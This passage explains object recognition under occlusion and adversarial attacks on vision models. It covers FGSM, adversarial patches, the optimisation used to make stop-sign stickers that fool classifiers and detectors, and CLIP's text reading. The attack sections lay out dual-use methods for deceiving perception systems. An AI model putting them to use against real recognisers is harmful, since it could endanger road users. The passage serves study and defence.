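Even the best model in Kassaw's comparison had more trouble with objects seen through many small gaps, such as a dog behind a fence or a bird among leaves. The videos had no labels for these cases, so the researchers imitated them by drawing grey lines and grids over complete objects, then compared the results with those for solid grey boxes that hid similar amounts. Five new participants labelled 50 pictures each.

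At high levels of occlusion, Swin and people did almost equally well with solid boxes, but Swin fell much further behind with grids. The reported difference between the two kinds of occluder was about 9 percentage points when 70 to 90 per cent of the object was hidden, about three times the gap between Swin and people in the main test.

In another experiment, with five more participants, the researchers covered 25, 50 or 75 per cent of each picture with a regular pattern of squares, and at each level they varied the width of the squares from 1 to 16 pixels. Relative to people, Swin did worse with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 pixels or more. With 16-pixel squares, the difference between Swin and people was minimal.

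One explanation is the size of the patches into which a transformer divides an image, which are typically 4 pixels wide in Swin. A large square covers some patches completely and leaves others clean, so the network can ignore the covered ones. Tiny squares mix occluder and object within nearly every patch. Kassaw and colleagues found that attention in a standard ViT, which has larger patches, was concentrated on the visible parts of the object when the squares were large. This effect weakened as the squares became smaller than a patch.

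Small pieces also create more false edges. If a chequerboard hides half of a picture 224 pixels wide, 16-pixel squares create 5,824 pixels of internal edge and 4-pixel squares create 24,640. The experiment does not separate the effect of these edges from that of mixed patches. Each test had only five people, so the size of the human advantage is approximate. Real leaves also differ from a grey grid in shape and colour.

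### Why transformers cope better with missing patches

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) report the most striking evidence in favour of transformers in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. They divided ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turned randomly chosen squares black. With half of each picture blacked out, the small transformer DeiT-S still classified 70 per cent of pictures correctly. ResNet-50, which has about as many adjustable weights, scored 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, scored 37 per cent with 90 per cent of each picture missing. Transformers also did better when the researchers removed mainly the object or mainly the background.

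Self-attention offers a way to ignore missing regions. If $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$ and $m_j$ measures how well that patch matches the one being updated, the mixture that updates it is

$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{m_j}}{\sum_i e^{m_i}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, so if the black patches match poorly, their weights shrink towards zero and the visible patches receive more. By contrast, the averaging step at the end of a CNN gives every position the same weight, $1/N$, whether it contains part of the object or part of a mask. The CNN's filters also respond to the borders of the black squares before the averaging.

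Naseer and colleagues found signs that trained transformers do redirect their attention in this way. Early layers attended to all areas of the picture, while later ones concentrated on what was still visible. The researchers also compared each network's final features for the original and damaged pictures, and found that damage changed ResNet-50's features much more than DeiT-B's. With a quarter of the squares missing, the correlation between the original and damaged features was 0.90 for DeiT-B and 0.32 for ResNet-50. With half missing, it was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

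However, the test suited transformers unusually well because the black squares lined up exactly with their patches, leaving each patch either intact or empty. For the CNN, the same squares created artificial edges across the whole picture. When Kassaw and colleagues used a single black box to hide more than half of an object, ResNet-50 still scored 54.0 per cent and DeiT 74.8. Their task had fewer classes, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from the black-squares test, but hiding half of an object clearly does not always make a CNN's accuracy collapse.

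Training also affects how well a model recognises partly hidden objects. In Kassaw's black-box test, the original ViT scored 25.8 per cent, far below both ResNet-50 and DeiT, which has essentially the same design as ViT but was trained differently. *MixPro* (2023) provides a more controlled comparison, in which a training method that mixes pictures through masks made DeiT-S more accurate at every level of missing patches, with no change to the design.

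A transformer does not need to reconstruct an object to cope with missing patches. Naseer and colleagues considered whether position embeddings might let it infer the missing content from the layout of the remaining patches. They found that transformers also tolerated shuffled patches fairly well, and concluded that position embeddings were not the source of this robustness. The evidence is indirect, because shuffling patches is different from removing them. But a system that collects local evidence from the visible patches would do well on both tests, so resistance to occlusion is poor evidence that a model sees the whole object.

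### Memory, parts and scenes

In 2018 Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues tried to help AlexNet fill in the missing parts of objects by attaching a memory called a Hopfield network. The memory stores patterns of activity that complete objects produce. When a partly hidden object produces an incomplete pattern, the memory updates it repeatedly until the pattern stops changing, ideally when it matches a stored one. This is a simple form of recurrence, in which a network's output feeds back into it.

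Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that the memory raised accuracy on objects behind plain masks from 40.9 to 46.8 per cent. For their images of vehicles behind real objects, it lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 46.0 per cent, and for complete vehicles from 85.4 to 77.7 per cent. They suggest that a mask mostly turns units off, leaving gaps in the pattern, while a real occluder also turns on the wrong units. The memory then has to correct false information as well as fill gaps. Its limited capacity may also have contributed to the lower accuracy, because a Hopfield network can store only about 0.15 patterns per unit, or roughly 600 for the 4,096 units used here.

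Zhu and colleagues' own model first detected parts such as wheels and licence plates from smaller features, then counted each part as evidence for a type of vehicle according to its position. For instance, a licence plate low in the picture counted strongly towards "bus". The model scored 67.0 per cent on the partly hidden vehicles, better than VGG-16 but far below people.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the part detector but discarded all information about where the parts were. Accuracy fell from 92.9 to 89.9 per cent on complete vehicles and from 67.0 to 58.9 per cent on partly hidden ones. A list of parts is therefore nearly enough when the whole vehicle is visible, but knowing where the visible parts belong becomes more useful when most of the others are hidden.

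CompositionalNets take the idea of parts further by grouping a CNN's internal features into clusters that act somewhat like parts. They then classify each region as object or occluder, and use only the object regions to choose the label. In earlier tests on vehicles, this worked better than ordinary CNNs. In Kassaw's comparison, CompositionalNets were the worst models at every level of occlusion, and they lost the most accuracy as more of the object was hidden. Kassaw and colleagues think this is because the objects and scenes varied much more. A car is mostly rigid, so its parts stay in similar places from one photograph to the next, while a cat can curl up, stretch or turn away. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) also note in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* that CompositionalNets struggle with heavy occlusion and are less good at telling complete objects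 apart.

King and colleagues tried using the surroundings to help detect partly hidden objects. One of their methods identifies the scene, such as a refrigerator or kitchen counter, then multiplies the detector's score for each object by how often that object appeared in such scenes during training. Another uses a separate detector for each kind of scene. On a small set of partly hidden groceries, the separate detectors raised recall, the share of objects correctly found, from 70.3 to 85.5 per cent, while multiplying the scores raised it only to 71.0 per cent.

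Scene knowledge can also cause errors. In the data, cartons of soya milk appeared in the refrigerator but never on the counter, so the multiplication rule would give a carton on the counter a score of zero, however clearly visible it was.

King and colleagues got their best results by training on a mixture of partly hidden and complete objects. Kassaw and colleagues had trained only on complete ones, partly because earlier work suggested that partly hidden examples did not help. The two tests differ too much to settle whether they do, but Kassaw's figures may understate how well a model can perform after training on the occluders it will be tested on.

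### Knowing what is hidden

A recogniser can name an object without representing its hidden parts, but a machine that has to act on the object may need to represent them. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Most failed more often when something hid the object they had to pick up than when something hid the container they had to put it in. Grasping an object requires locating it precisely, including its hidden part.

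In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) test this kind of knowledge in vision-language models with O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions. They generated plausible occluders and pasted them into photographs of complete objects, so they knew exactly what each occluder hid. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the volunteers and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 22 models tested.

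| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 84.5 | 97.0 | 50 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 76.7 | 96.7 | 50 |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 66.3 | 91.3 | 25 |
| What follows from its complete form? | 51.1 | 84.0 | 25 |
| What share of it is hidden? | 32.5 | 79.0 | 25 |
| Average | 62.2 | 89.6 | 35 |

Many models tended to treat a partly hidden object as complete, and when they misjudged how much was hidden, they usually guessed too low. The models' average accuracy in choosing the right description of the complete object fell from 57.3 per cent when less than a fifth of it was hidden to 36.8 per cent when at least two-fifths was. Letting three models reason at length before answering raised their averages by about 5 points.

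Newer models have replaced those in O-Bench, and some do much better on related tasks. In *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a black rectangle on photographs of grouped objects, such as chairs in a circle, and asked whether the rectangle covered at least one of the objects. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy when the rectangle covered an object and its accuracy when it did not. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 94.26 per cent, and five people averaged 99.41 per cent.

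The models reported hidden objects that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. GPT-5.6-Terra missed only 0.8 per cent of the hidden objects but reported one behind 10.7 per cent of the rectangles that covered only background. Across all eight models, the averages were 5.9 and 39.3 per cent. In a simpler test, the researchers placed the rectangle outside a complete square of 25 balls. Qwen3-VL wrongly reported a ball behind it in 86 per cent of the pictures when it was 50 pixels from the square, and in 4 per cent when it was 300 pixels away. The model evidently treated nearness to visible balls as evidence of a hidden one, even though the square already looked complete. Adding written advice about clusters and complete arrangements raised its score on the photographs from 76.1 to 86.0 per cent.

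This bias doesn't necessarily contradict the O-Bench finding that models too often denied that anything was hidden, because the two tests asked different questions. O-Bench asked whether a visible object continued behind something, while Lin and colleagues asked whether there was another object. Both tests require a model to use the visible layout to work out where objects end, and the errors suggest that many models do this unreliably.

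Other tests from 2026 found larger gaps. In *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 11 vision-language models averaged 18.7 per cent on pictures that people have to piece together, while seven people averaged 66.4 per cent. The same models recognised 78.4 per cent of ordinary animal photographs. Only one of the 12 kinds of puzzle directly involved occlusion, by covering strokes of letters. The others included mirrored text and words hidden in scenery, so the average is weak evidence about occlusion specifically.

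Models can also report parts that are not there. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked whether that part was visible. Nine models released in 2026 answered at least 94 per cent of the questions about the original photographs correctly. On the edited ones, they detected the absence only 40 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 97.6 per cent for three people. All nine models described the missing part as clearly visible more often than as hard to see. Their answers apparently followed how the object typically looks, even when the picture contradicted it.

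Such expectations can be useful when a part really is hidden. In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, Yun and Yang (2026) had GPT-4o estimate the full size of a partly hidden object and describe what was missing. An image generator then painted in the missing part. Unless the researchers masked the occluder first, GPT-4o tended to describe it too, and the generator painted parts of it into the object. With masking, the method improved on earlier ones by 5.49 per cent at outlining the complete object. It improved by only 2.92 per cent at naming the object, as one would expect if the visible parts are usually enough for a label.

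## How an optimised sticker changes the label

A sticker hides part of a sign, just as a leaf would, but the sticker's designer can also choose a pattern that raises a particular recogniser's score for a wrong label. The recogniser can then mislabel the sign even though most of it is still visible.

### Why a small sticker can outweigh the rest of the sign

An invented recogniser calculates each label's logit by averaging its scores over a grid of 24 by 24 positions, or 576 in all. For a photograph of a stop sign, "stop" scores 2 at every position and "speed limit" scores 0, so the logits are 2 and 0. A blank card over 36 positions, a sixteenth of the picture, sets both scores to zero there. The logit for "stop" falls to 2 × 540 ÷ 576 = 1.875 and "speed limit" stays at 0, so the label doesn't change, and even a card over the whole picture would only produce a tie.

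A sticker over the same 36 positions can do more, because its pattern can score highly for "speed limit". If it scores $r$ at each covered position, the average over the picture is $36r \div 576$, or $r \div 16$, which exceeds 1.875 when $r$ exceeds 30. With $r = 60$, the logit for "speed limit" would be 3.75, and softmax would give it a probability of 0.87 if these were the only two classes.

The sticker can also push the score for "stop" below zero at the positions it covers, since only the difference between the two labels matters. If "stop" leads by $m$ at every uncovered position and the sticker covers a share $f$ of the picture, "speed limit" wins when its lead inside the sticker is greater than

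$$m\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

Halving the sticker's area raises the lead it needs from 30 to 62. A smaller sticker needs a more extreme score, but averaging doesn't limit how much one position can contribute, so some defences clip the scores.

In a deep CNN, a sticker also affects scores beyond its own edges because receptive fields overlap, and in a transformer it can affect other patches through self-attention. The example assumes that some pattern scores 30 where ordinary pieces of the sign score 2, but finding such a pattern takes a search.

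### Following the gradient

The search for an adversarial example uses the same kind of calculation as training. During training, a computer works out how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and works out how a slight change in each pixel would change the loss. Together, these effects form the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Changing the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label makes that label less probable. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead.

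Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x,y)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value rises or falls by the same small amount $\epsilon$.

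Many small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the $n$ values in the picture, with weights of average size $m$. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and, for illustration, every weight has a made-up size of 0.01. Moving each value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, then raises the score by about 5.9. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.015.

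A sticker changes fewer pixels but changes each of them far more. In the same weighted sum, covering a sixteenth of a mid-grey picture with a sticker whose every value is set to its maximum or minimum raises the score by about 47.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried their method on handwritten digits with $\epsilon$ at 0.25, a quarter of the range from white to black. People can still read digits altered this much. A simple linear classifier got 99.9 per cent of them wrong, which shows that a recogniser does not need many layers to be vulnerable. A neural network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Altering the pixels of an ImageNet photograph by the smallest recordable step was enough to change GoogLeNet's label.

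Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around a given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks are this close to linear. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. The path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many regions, generally more than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption. Small effects could still add up, since a function made of many linear pieces can rise fairly steadily. But the result suggests that a gradient is reliable only over a short distance, and many attacks take hundreds of small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

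### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Adding up small effects explains how a faint pattern can change a score, but not why a network learned to respond to it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many such patterns are real evidence of an image's class. Training reinforces whatever separates the classes, even patterns people cannot see or make sense of.

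They define a feature $f$ as any number computed from a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from some permitted set, such as all changes too small to notice:

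$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the picture can make it indicate the wrong one. An example would be a faint speckle that is more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, if an invisible change to the picture could reverse it.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a new class at random for each picture. They altered the picture slightly until a trained network gave it the new label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting training set was full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained a second network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The second network labelled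 63.3 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing.

A harder version assigned the new labels by a fixed rule. For instance, every picture of a dog was labelled a cat. A network that learned the visible features of these pictures would label real dogs as cats. The network trained on them still labelled 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. The slight alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the new class.

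This account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn some of the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much the relabelling experiment proves, because the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In one version, the second network reached 88 per cent accuracy, and he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of that to such traces. That leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. The objection is also weaker when the images are relabelled by a fixed rule, because the visible features then point consistently to the wrong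 label.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model only on unaltered, mislabelled pictures, and it still did well on correctly labelled ones. He concluded that the experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. If so, the second network may have succeeded partly because the wrong labels carry information about the first network, rather than because of new patterns in the pictures.

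In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than properties of the photographs. A network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures, and they do not fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every adversarial example depends on them.

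*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later tested whether these features are useful to networks trained in other ways. Li and colleagues made training pictures that contained only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a new network trained on these pictures with labels kept about 65 per cent of the accuracy it would have had with ordinary pictures. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, kept only 7 per cent, and one trained to remove noise from pictures kept 14 per cent. Pictures containing only robust features worked well for all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. The test is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because the features came from a network trained on labels, and the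 other methods may have shortcuts of their own.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, write that no explanation of adversarial changes is widely accepted. The relabelling experiment does show, however, that a network can correctly label an ordinary photograph using evidence that a person looking at it would not notice. Features that people can recognise, such as fur, wheels and letter strokes, are therefore only part of the network's evidence.

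### Surviving a change of distance and angle

Changing a sign on a street is harder than changing an image file. The camera may not register a faint pattern, and the sign's size and angle in the picture change as a car approaches.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that this defeats the attack. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures to fool the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With one of their three methods, YOLO found 29 per cent of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65 per cent of the unaltered ones. From a metre and a half, it found 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the unaltered ones, so the alteration made almost no difference. They expected a self-driving car to misread such a sign only within a small range of distances.

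Lu and colleagues' own results suggest a way to avoid the problem. YOLO missed most of the unaltered prints from the greater distance, which left little room for an attack to show an effect. When they used alterations computed for a separate sign classifier, one method worked better from further away, cutting detection to 70 per cent of the normal rate at half a metre and to 23 per cent at a metre and a half. They think this is because the alterations were coarser and so easier to see from a distance. None of the three methods took distance into account when computing the change.

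Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did take it into account, by making one change work on average over many views. If $t$ is a way of viewing the object, drawn at random from a set $T$ that covers different distances, angles and lighting, they look for the altered version $x'$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\,\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\right].$$

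The first term is larger when the network gives a higher probability to the chosen wrong label $y_t$. In the second term, $d$ measures how different the altered and original objects look to a person, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. At each step the computer samples some views, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern using the average. A pattern that works at only one distance scores low on average, so the search favours patterns that work at many distances.

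Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 altered photographs, each in 1,000 random variations of size, rotation, position, brightness and noise. The network Inception-v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4 per cent of the time. It did so 83.4 per cent of the time across 200 combinations of a simulated solid object and a wrong label. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a surface computed to make the network label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from many angles, the network labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and "turtle" twice. It labelled a baseball designed to pass for an espresso as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

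Only the colours on the turtle's surface had changed. Its complete shape was visible in the photographs, but this was evidently not enough to keep the label correct. The results also support part of the objection by Lu and colleagues, because a pattern that has to work over a wider range of views generally needs a larger and more visible change.

### A sticker for any scene

An attacker who doesn't try to hide the change can make it much stronger. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) completely replaced part of the picture instead of slightly altering all of it. They optimised the patch's average effect across different photographs and positions, so that one printed sticker would work in scenes its designers had never seen.

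In a demonstration in "Adversarial Patch" (2017), VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene as "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. The sticker did not touch or hide the banana, so occlusion did not cause the error.

Brown and colleagues compared their patches with a picture of a real toaster, pasted at random sizes and places into ImageNet photographs. The real toaster was far less effective. They explain that a classifier has to give a single label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In the averaging example, the toaster picture might score 5 at the positions it covers, and the patch 60. The label "toaster" therefore does not imply that the picture contains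 no banana. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector might report a toaster beside a banana.

The most effective patches were computed with full access to the networks they were tested on. In another test, a patch computed from four networks and tried on a fifth had to be considerably larger to work than changes made for one known picture and network. A printed patch made without access to a phone app's network had some effect on the app, but only when the patch filled much of the picture.

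### The stop-sign experiment

Eykholt and colleagues faced all of these constraints at once. They had to leave the background alone, print the pattern in real ink, keep it from looking suspicious, and make it work from a moving car. They searched for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\Big(f_\theta\big(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)\big),\; y^*\Big).$$

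The symbols have these meanings:

- $M_x$ is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the picture. Multiplying $\delta$ by it removes any change outside the permitted areas, so that the background stays as it was and the result resembles graffiti.
- $\lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change that remains, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises it.
- NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the sticker, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every printable one. A colour that matches any printable one exactly therefore adds nothing.
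- $\mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}$ is an average over pictures $x_i$ of the sign under different conditions. For each picture, $T_i$ moves and distorts the sticker to fit the sign as it appears there.
- $J$ is the loss for the target label $y^*$, here "Speed Limit 45", when the classifier $f_\theta$ sees the altered sign. A lower loss means a higher probability for that label.

The last term is close to the average that Athalye and colleagues used. The main difference is that they simulated every view, while Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles, because a simulation can miss some of what happens outdoors.

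The classifier was a small CNN that the researchers had trained themselves. It had three convolutional layers and distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign with 91 per cent accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017), describes training it on 4,083 pictures, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, including 500 of stop signs and 114 of "Speed Limit 45" signs. The researchers also attacked a second classifier, which was trained mainly on German signs and was about 95 per cent accurate.

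For the stationary test, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by test, they filmed from a car that approached the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. They also ran both tests on a clean sign, and the American classifier labelled it correctly every time. The table shows how often the altered signs received the target label.

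| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster resembling a faded stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 37 |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

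With the black and white stickers on the sign, the American classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of between 0.37 and 0.79 in the 15 stationary photographs. "Stop" came second in 13 of them, and in one it was only 6 percentage points behind. Much of the evidence for a stop sign therefore remained, as one would expect with most of the red octagon still visible, but the evidence for the target label outweighed it. The same happens in the averaging example, although this classifier's last layer has a separate weight for each position rather than taking a plain average.

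The figure of 84.8 per cent is only a rough estimate, because there were few photographs and frames from the same drive resemble one another. The researchers compared the stickered sign with a clean one, not with one bearing plain stickers of the same size and position, so the results alone don't show how much of the effect came from optimisation and how much from merely covering the sign. But plain stickers would be unlikely to produce the researchers' chosen label, one of 16 possible wrong labels, in every photograph.

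A larger obstacle to applying the results to cars is that the researchers knew the classifier's design and weights. They argue that an attacker could come close to this by studying a vehicle's system, but did not test an attack without that knowledge. Cropping the signs carefully by hand helped the attack but was not essential to it. When the researchers used a less exact, partly random procedure that kept most of the sign in view, the American classifier gave the target label about 70 per cent of the time and some wrong label about 90 per cent of the time.

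The effect also occurs in larger classifiers. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, labelled a microwave oven with a single sticker on it "phone" in 9 of 10 photographs. It labelled a coffee mug with a single sticker on it "cash machine" in 10 of 14.

### Do detectors resist the stickers?

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the sticker researchers' photographs and videos of the altered stop signs. Both detected the signs about as well as ordinary ones.

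They gave several reasons. Closely cropping a sign and resizing it to a fixed number of pixels removes most of the effect of distance, which would otherwise disrupt the pattern. A detector's inexact boxes would also disrupt it. A picture 32 pixels across has so few pixels that changing a small number can matter a great deal, while each prediction in YOLO draws on an area at least 64 pixels across.

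These are plausible reasons why a detector is harder to fool, but the test could not show that they were the cause, because the sticker researchers had computed their pattern for one small classifier. It might have failed on any other network, including another classifier. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that it was impossible.

Two months later, three of the same four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They took frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a pattern that lowered the average "stop sign" score from the detector Faster R-CNN across all the frames. A tiny change was enough for a single picture, but a pattern that worked across many views required large, obvious changes to the whole face of the sign.

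The researchers printed three such patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. The two milder patterns only occasionally fooled Faster R-CNN, but the most extreme fooled it much more often under some conditions. With trees behind the sign, the detector found a bright version of this pattern in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. When the altered sign was nearby and against the sky, the detector found it in 22 of 24 frames. Changing only a small area, as a sticker would, sometimes fooled the detector in edited video when the sign was distant, but not when it was nearer.

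Lu and colleagues suspected that subtle and obvious changes work in different ways. Subtle changes would depend on the combined effect of many tiny numerical changes, which any disturbance can upset, while obvious ones would contain patterns that the network recognises much as it recognises a real object. In one test that fits this idea, halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again restored detection in all 10 pictures with subtle changes, but raised it only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames for one of the patterns designed to work across many views. However, the patterns had also been optimised to survive changes in size, which could explain the result without two separate mechanisms.

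The sticker researchers replied with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), in which they computed patterns for a detector from the start. They covered a stop sign with a printed poster or added stickers to it, and a newer version of YOLO failed to recognise the signs in over 85 per cent of frames in a laboratory video. They had not designed the poster for Faster R-CNN, but it also fooled that detector in 85.9 per cent of laboratory frames and 40.2 per cent of outdoor ones. In preliminary tests, they also made harmless-looking stickers that caused a detector to report objects that weren't there. The pattern must have caused these false reports, whereas a detector could in principle miss a stop sign just because part of it is covered.

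Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) addressed the point about inexact boxes more directly in *ShapeShifter*. They adapted averaging over views to Faster R-CNN, so the pattern had to produce the wrong label in many boxes of different sizes at once. The detector consistently labelled their printed stop signs as other objects.

Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the attacks that existed when they wrote, and that a detector is harder to fool than a classifier given cropped pictures. They were wrong to suspect that varying distances and boxes might make fooling a detector impossible. The fall from 85.9 to 40.2 per cent outdoors shows that real conditions still weaken an attack considerably. All of these tests used research versions of detectors that examined one frame at a time, whereas a car on sale may combine frames or use other information about the road.

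### Later attacks

Since 2018, much of the research has tried to make physical attacks less conspicuous, or to make them work without access to the recogniser's weights. Researchers have made attacks look like rust, snow and ordinary graffiti, and some have used shadows or projected light, which leave no trace afterwards. An attacker without access to the weights can compute a pattern on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target, or try many patterns on the target and use its answers to pick the ones that work.

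Ji and colleagues observe that most stickers cover the numbers, letters or arrows on a sign, where drivers look first. Their own patches follow the rim and leave the main symbol uncovered. They train a second network to generate the patches, whereas Eykholt and colleagues optimised each sticker separately. The network's loss rewards both fooling the recogniser and matching the sign's colour, texture and how coarse or fine its pattern is.

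The patches' best success rate was 90 per cent, and they also had some effect on recognisers they were not designed for. Printed versions still worked from different distances and angles. These recognisers were classifiers, so the results do not show how well a rim patch would work on a detector that has to find the sign first.

Such a patch leaves the number on a speed limit sign readable, so a driver can still identify the sign without relying on its rim. The patch should not affect a recogniser that identifies signs mainly by reading the symbol. The success of these patches therefore suggests that recognisers rely a good deal on pieces of the rim.

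## Stickers with words on them

A word in ordinary handwriting can mislead some vision-language models, even without an optimised pattern, because training on captioned pictures has taught them to read.

### Matching pictures to captions

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector that can be compared with it. Each training step compares every picture's vector with every caption's in a batch of captioned pictures from the internet. It then adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector moves closer to its own caption's and further from the others.

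If one picture in the batch shows a café with its name over the door, and the caption gives the name, the easiest way to find the right caption is to read the sign. Training therefore rewards reading, just as it rewards detecting fur when fur separates the classes. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, attribute these models' bias towards text to captions that repeat visible words instead of describing the picture.

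To classify a picture, the user writes a short caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of an apple". If $u$ is the picture's vector and $v_c$ is the vector of the caption for label $c$, CLIP scores the label by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v_c) = \frac{u \cdot v_c}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v_c \rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. CLIP picks the label with the highest cosine. To get probabilities, it multiplies the cosines by a fixed number and applies softmax.

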